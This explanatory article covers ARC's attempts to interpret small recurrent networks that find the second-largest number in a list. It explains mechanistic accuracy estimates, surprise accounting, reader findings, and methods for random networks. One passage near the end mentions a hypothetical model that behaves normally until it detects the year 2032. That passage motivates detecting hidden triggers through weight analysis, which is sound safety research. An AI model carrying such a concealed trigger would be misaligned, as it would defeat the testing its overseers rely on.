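|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 99.99% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 98.5% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 160 | 95.3% |

When unrolled, the largest network has 2,624 connections but only 432 adjustable weights. Each of its 16 hidden units needs ten response plots, one for each step, and the last plot has ten inputs.

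### Ten parameters

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The whole function can be plotted on a plane with axes x₀ and x₁, and the correct decision boundary is the diagonal x₀ = x₁.

ARC first rescaled the hidden units, which doesn't change a ReLU network's function, so that their input weights became 1 and −1. After the first number, the two activities are therefore ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second number, they are

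h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − p·ReLU(x₀) + q·ReLU(−x₀))
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + r·ReLU(x₀) − s·ReLU(−x₀))

In the trained network, p and s are between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. The second position's score minus the first's is Δ = Bh₂ − Ah₁, where A and B are positive because of the signs of the output weights. The network is right if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger.

Working through the cases gives six linear regions:

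| Where | Units on | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0, x₁ < px₀ | 2 | B(rx₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ > 0, px₀ < x₁ < rx₀ | 1 and 2 | (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| x₀ > 0, x₁ > rx₀ | 1 | A(px₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ > sx₀ | 1 | A(qx₀ − x₁) |
| x₀ < 0, qx₀ < x₁ < sx₀ | 1 and 2 | (Aq + Bs)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| x₀ < 0, x₁ < qx₀ | 2 | B(sx₀ − x₁) |

The answer is right whenever only one unit is on. In the first row, for example, x₁ < px₀ ≤ x₀ ≤ rx₀, so x₀ is the larger number and Δ is correctly positive. The other three rows with one active unit follow from similar comparisons.

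The diagonal runs through the two regions where both units are on. There the boundary is exactly right only if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ have the same size, and training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048. This mismatch tilts the boundary away from the diagonal by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The tilt leaves a wedge of wrong answers on each side of the origin, and the two wedges together take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full turn of 2π. Since the normal distribution is the same in every direction, the network should be wrong on about one list in 2π × 2,048, or roughly one in 13,000. ARC measured an error rate very close to this.

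Plots of the separate hidden units would not show the boundary. One example has p = 0.5, q = 1.2, r = 1.5, s = 0.8 and A = B = 1. For positive x₀, unit 1 turns on as x₁ rises past 0.5x₀, and unit 2 turns off as x₁ rises past 1.5x₀. Neither unit turns on or off at the diagonal, but in both regions where they are on together, Δ = 2(x₀ − x₁), which is zero on the diagonal. At (1, 1.2) the activities are 0.7 and 0.3, so Δ is −0.4 and the network correctly outputs the first position.

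ARC also built a perfect version by hand, with p, q, r and s all equal to 1 and output weights of 1 and −1. Because ReLU(x₀) − ReLU(−x₀) is just x₀, the last hidden activities simplify to

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀), h₂ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The first position's score is h₁ − h₂ = x₁ − x₀, and the second position's is x₀ − x₁. For the list 3, 1, the activities are 0 and 2 and the scores are −2 and 2, so the network chooses the second position. The regions where both units are on have disappeared, and each unit now switches exactly on the diagonal.

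### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The usual way to find a network's accuracy is to test it on random examples. ARC instead calculates the accuracy from the weights, as in the derivation of the 1-in-13,000 error rate, and calls the result a mechanistic estimate. That calculation took only a handful of operations. Random testing would need about 1.3 million lists to estimate an error rate this small to within 10%.

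ARC's practical standard for an explanation is that it should produce an estimate at least as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computation. Testing the 432-parameter network on 1,000 random lists takes about 2.6 million multiplications and gives an estimate of its accuracy that is typically off by 0.7 percentage points. Four times as many lists would halve this error. Because there are ten positions, one could guess before any analysis that the network is right 10% of the time, which is also a mechanistic estimate but a very bad one.

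An estimate for a single network could be close by luck. ARC therefore proposes averaging the squared error over many copies of the network with noise added to their weights, or over networks from different training runs, which takes more compute.

A mechanistic estimate doesn't have to be a proof. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs must allow for the worst case of every interaction between a network's parts, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour being studied. For large networks, this makes the guarantees too loose to be useful. ARC prefers to assume that parts don't interact in any special way unless someone has found that they do. By the same reasoning, we would expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. However, new evidence of structure can overturn an estimate made this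 way.

### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's stricter standard, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much coincidence remains once we have an explanation. A coincidence with a probability of ½ counts as 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/2,048 counts as 11. The total is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them:

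| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| The last gate is an OR, and one half of the circuit negates the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each of the 256 results is less surprising once we know the last gate is an OR. The final explanation removes the surprise completely, because "something or its opposite" is always true. This explanation uses 1 bit for the last gate, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pattern of ANDs and ORs.

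By this standard, we fully understand a network when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. A lookup table can count as a full explanation of a network that memorizes facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size
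- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one active unit
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left over. ARC has not measured how much optimization training supplied, but considers about this much plausible because training probably had to bring the coefficients close together.

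The tally also seems to count four checks twice. In the first row of the table of regions, for example, the coefficients are Br and B, so comparing them is the same as checking whether r is larger than 1. Without the repeats, the total is 36 bits. The difference hardly matters here, but it shows that the total depends on who is counting. Even counting the OR gate as a single bit assumes that AND and OR were the only possibilities and equally likely.

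### Thirty-two parameters

The 32-parameter network can still be drawn. Because it has no biases, multiplying all three numbers by the same positive factor doesn't change its answer, so the surface of a sphere can show all its answers. The correct picture has six equal segments, like an orange, one for each order of the three numbers. Each position is the right answer in two opposite segments. An accuracy of 98.5% means the network's picture is wrong on 1.5% of the surface.

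ARC could have checked the linear regions one by one, as with the smaller network, but decided that this would no longer be an adequate explanation. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so in deep networks a list of checks would contain far more bits than the weights, which set an upper limit on the bits of optimization. The computation would grow just as fast, so random testing would take less compute.

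ARC used approximate symmetries of the network to shorten the analysis. The task itself has an obvious symmetry, because reversing the signs of three numbers leaves the same number in the middle. If a network behaves nearly the same way on a list and its sign-reversed version, one calculation can cover two regions.

ARC estimated this network's accuracy in two ways, which rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. Both estimates roughly match the accuracy found by random testing. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, though it is less certain than it is about the smaller one. The analysis also led to a handmade version of the network that is 99.99% accurate.

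### Four hundred and thirty-two parameters

In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for hidden units that form small, nearly separate circuits. Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14 units. With their weights rounded to whole numbers, reading a number x changes their activities to

new u₂ = ReLU(u₂ + u₄)
new u₄ = ReLU(x − u₂ − u₄)

Together, u₂ and u₄ keep track of the largest number so far. Suppose their sum equals this maximum, m. After the next number, x, u₂ is m and u₄ is the amount by which x exceeds m, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is then the larger of x and m, which is the new maximum. Both units start at zero, so the tracked maximum is never below zero, even if every number in the list is negative.

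Units 6 and 7 compare this record with the latest number:

new u₆ = ReLU(u₂ − x)
new u₇ = ReLU(u₂ + u₄ − x)

The table follows these four units through the list 0.5, −0.3, 1.2, 0.8.

| Number read | u₂ | u₄ | u₂ + u₄ | u₆ | u₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Unit 7 computes how far the latest number is below the maximum so far. Unit 6 does the same but leaves the previous number out of the maximum. In the last row, unit 7 is on and unit 6 is off, so only the previous number, 1.2, is larger than 0.8. That makes 1.2 the largest number so far and 0.8 the second-largest. Unit 1 uses the four other units to compute the same distance, but leaves out the number two places before the latest.

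ARC extended this idea in a handmade network that computes ten such maxima, each leaving out a different number in the list. Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. The handmade network is 99% accurate but uses 22 hidden units, six more than the trained one.

The trained network must therefore work differently, at least in part. ARC's account covers five of the network's 16 hidden units. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, so they don't separate into small circuits. ARC hasn't matched most of the trained units to units in the handmade network. Rounding the weights is also a problem, because its effect grows as the analysis moves to units that depend on several others. ARC has not been able to use what it knows to produce an adequate estimate of the 95.3% accuracy.

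### What readers found

ARC asked readers for a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation. One commenter reported that the signals into units 1, 6, 7 and 8 are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variance, though only about 95% in some cases. The commenter could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this pattern, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

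Another reader, Keane, set every number except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. Its errors therefore seem to come from the smaller numbers, which should not affect the answer. Switching off almost any hidden unit greatly reduced the accuracy, whereas no single unit mattered much in Bullinaria's oversized reading network.

Keane then looked at which units are on at each step after the network has read one of the two largest numbers. This on/off pattern was quite stable. When the pattern is fixed, the remaining steps reduce to one linear function, so each pair of positions for the two largest numbers has its own linear function. When the largest number comes first, three directions in the space of output scores account for 94 to 98% of the scores' variance. When the second-largest comes first, a single direction accounts for 87 to 93%.

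These findings make the network's last steps simple enough to plot, but they come largely from watching it run. Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher who had studied these models, replied that estimating the accuracy would require deducing such correlations from the weights. Later in 2026 he called the readers' progress "fairly marginal" and wrote that the challenge was not much closer to a solution. He had seen no other work on these models in the previous six months. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on August 31, Hilton (2026) still presented the networks as uninterpreted and argued for estimates that match random testing as a "practical intermediate target" on the way to complete understanding.

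### Success on random networks

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. In 2025 it decided to focus on outperforming random sampling, according to its *Competing with sampling*. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that does this for feed-forward networks with wide layers and random weights. The method follows the distribution of the activities through the layers by updating its cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the mean and the variance. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but in practice a small share of them takes up most of the running time, so the advantage may be smaller when measured in time. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems.

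ARC also set up a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the method for random networks. After a warm-up round, Hilton announced $50,000 in prizes for a phase using networks with 32 hidden layers instead of 8, because ARC's algorithms perform poorly on deep networks. The best warm-up entries mostly fed cumulant estimates into another trained network.

None of this solves the 432-parameter case. We can reasonably assume that a random network's weights have no hidden pattern, but training creates patterns, and an estimate that misses them can be badly wrong.

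### Is a full explanation necessary?

ARC arguably demands more from an explanation than most people need. The account of units 2, 4, 6 and 7 lets a reader predict how those units respond to a new list. It also led to a handmade network that makes about a fifth as many errors as the trained one. Nanda and colleagues likewise tested their explanation of a modular addition network without deriving the network's accuracy from its weights. This kind of knowledge may be enough for someone who wants to repair a network or remove an unwanted behaviour.

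ARC's answer depends on whether the goal is complete understanding, which it calls "ambitious" interpretability, or something more "pragmatic". It argues that ambitious researchers have spent too little effort on fully understanding slightly complex models. Since large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, ARC regards fully understanding its small models as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. This seems right for complete understanding, but it doesn't show that partial understanding of a large model has to wait. A small network may also be harder to read for its size, because each of its few units has to do several jobs that a larger network could divide among many units.

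The case for a demanding standard is stronger when failures are rare. In an earlier talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests before then might never trigger the failure, whereas analyzing the weights might reveal it. So far, on language models with one to four layers, his team's methods that used the network's internals have beaten simple random sampling, but more sophisticated methods that didn't use the internals have done better.

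A measurable target also has advantages over the older aim of "complete reverse-engineering", which *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* contrasts with ARC's clearer goal. Two researchers can more easily agree on whether an estimate was within 0.7 percentage points than on whether a description of unit 6 is a good explanation.

However, a good estimate may not help anyone understand the network better. ARC wants an automatic method that scales to large models, and it admits that its approach is perhaps not "interpretability". Hilton gave a related reason for keeping trained networks out of the contest. Entrants could use a lot of computation in advance to fit a formula that predicts a network's average output from its weights, and that formula could be very accurate without explaining how any of the networks work.
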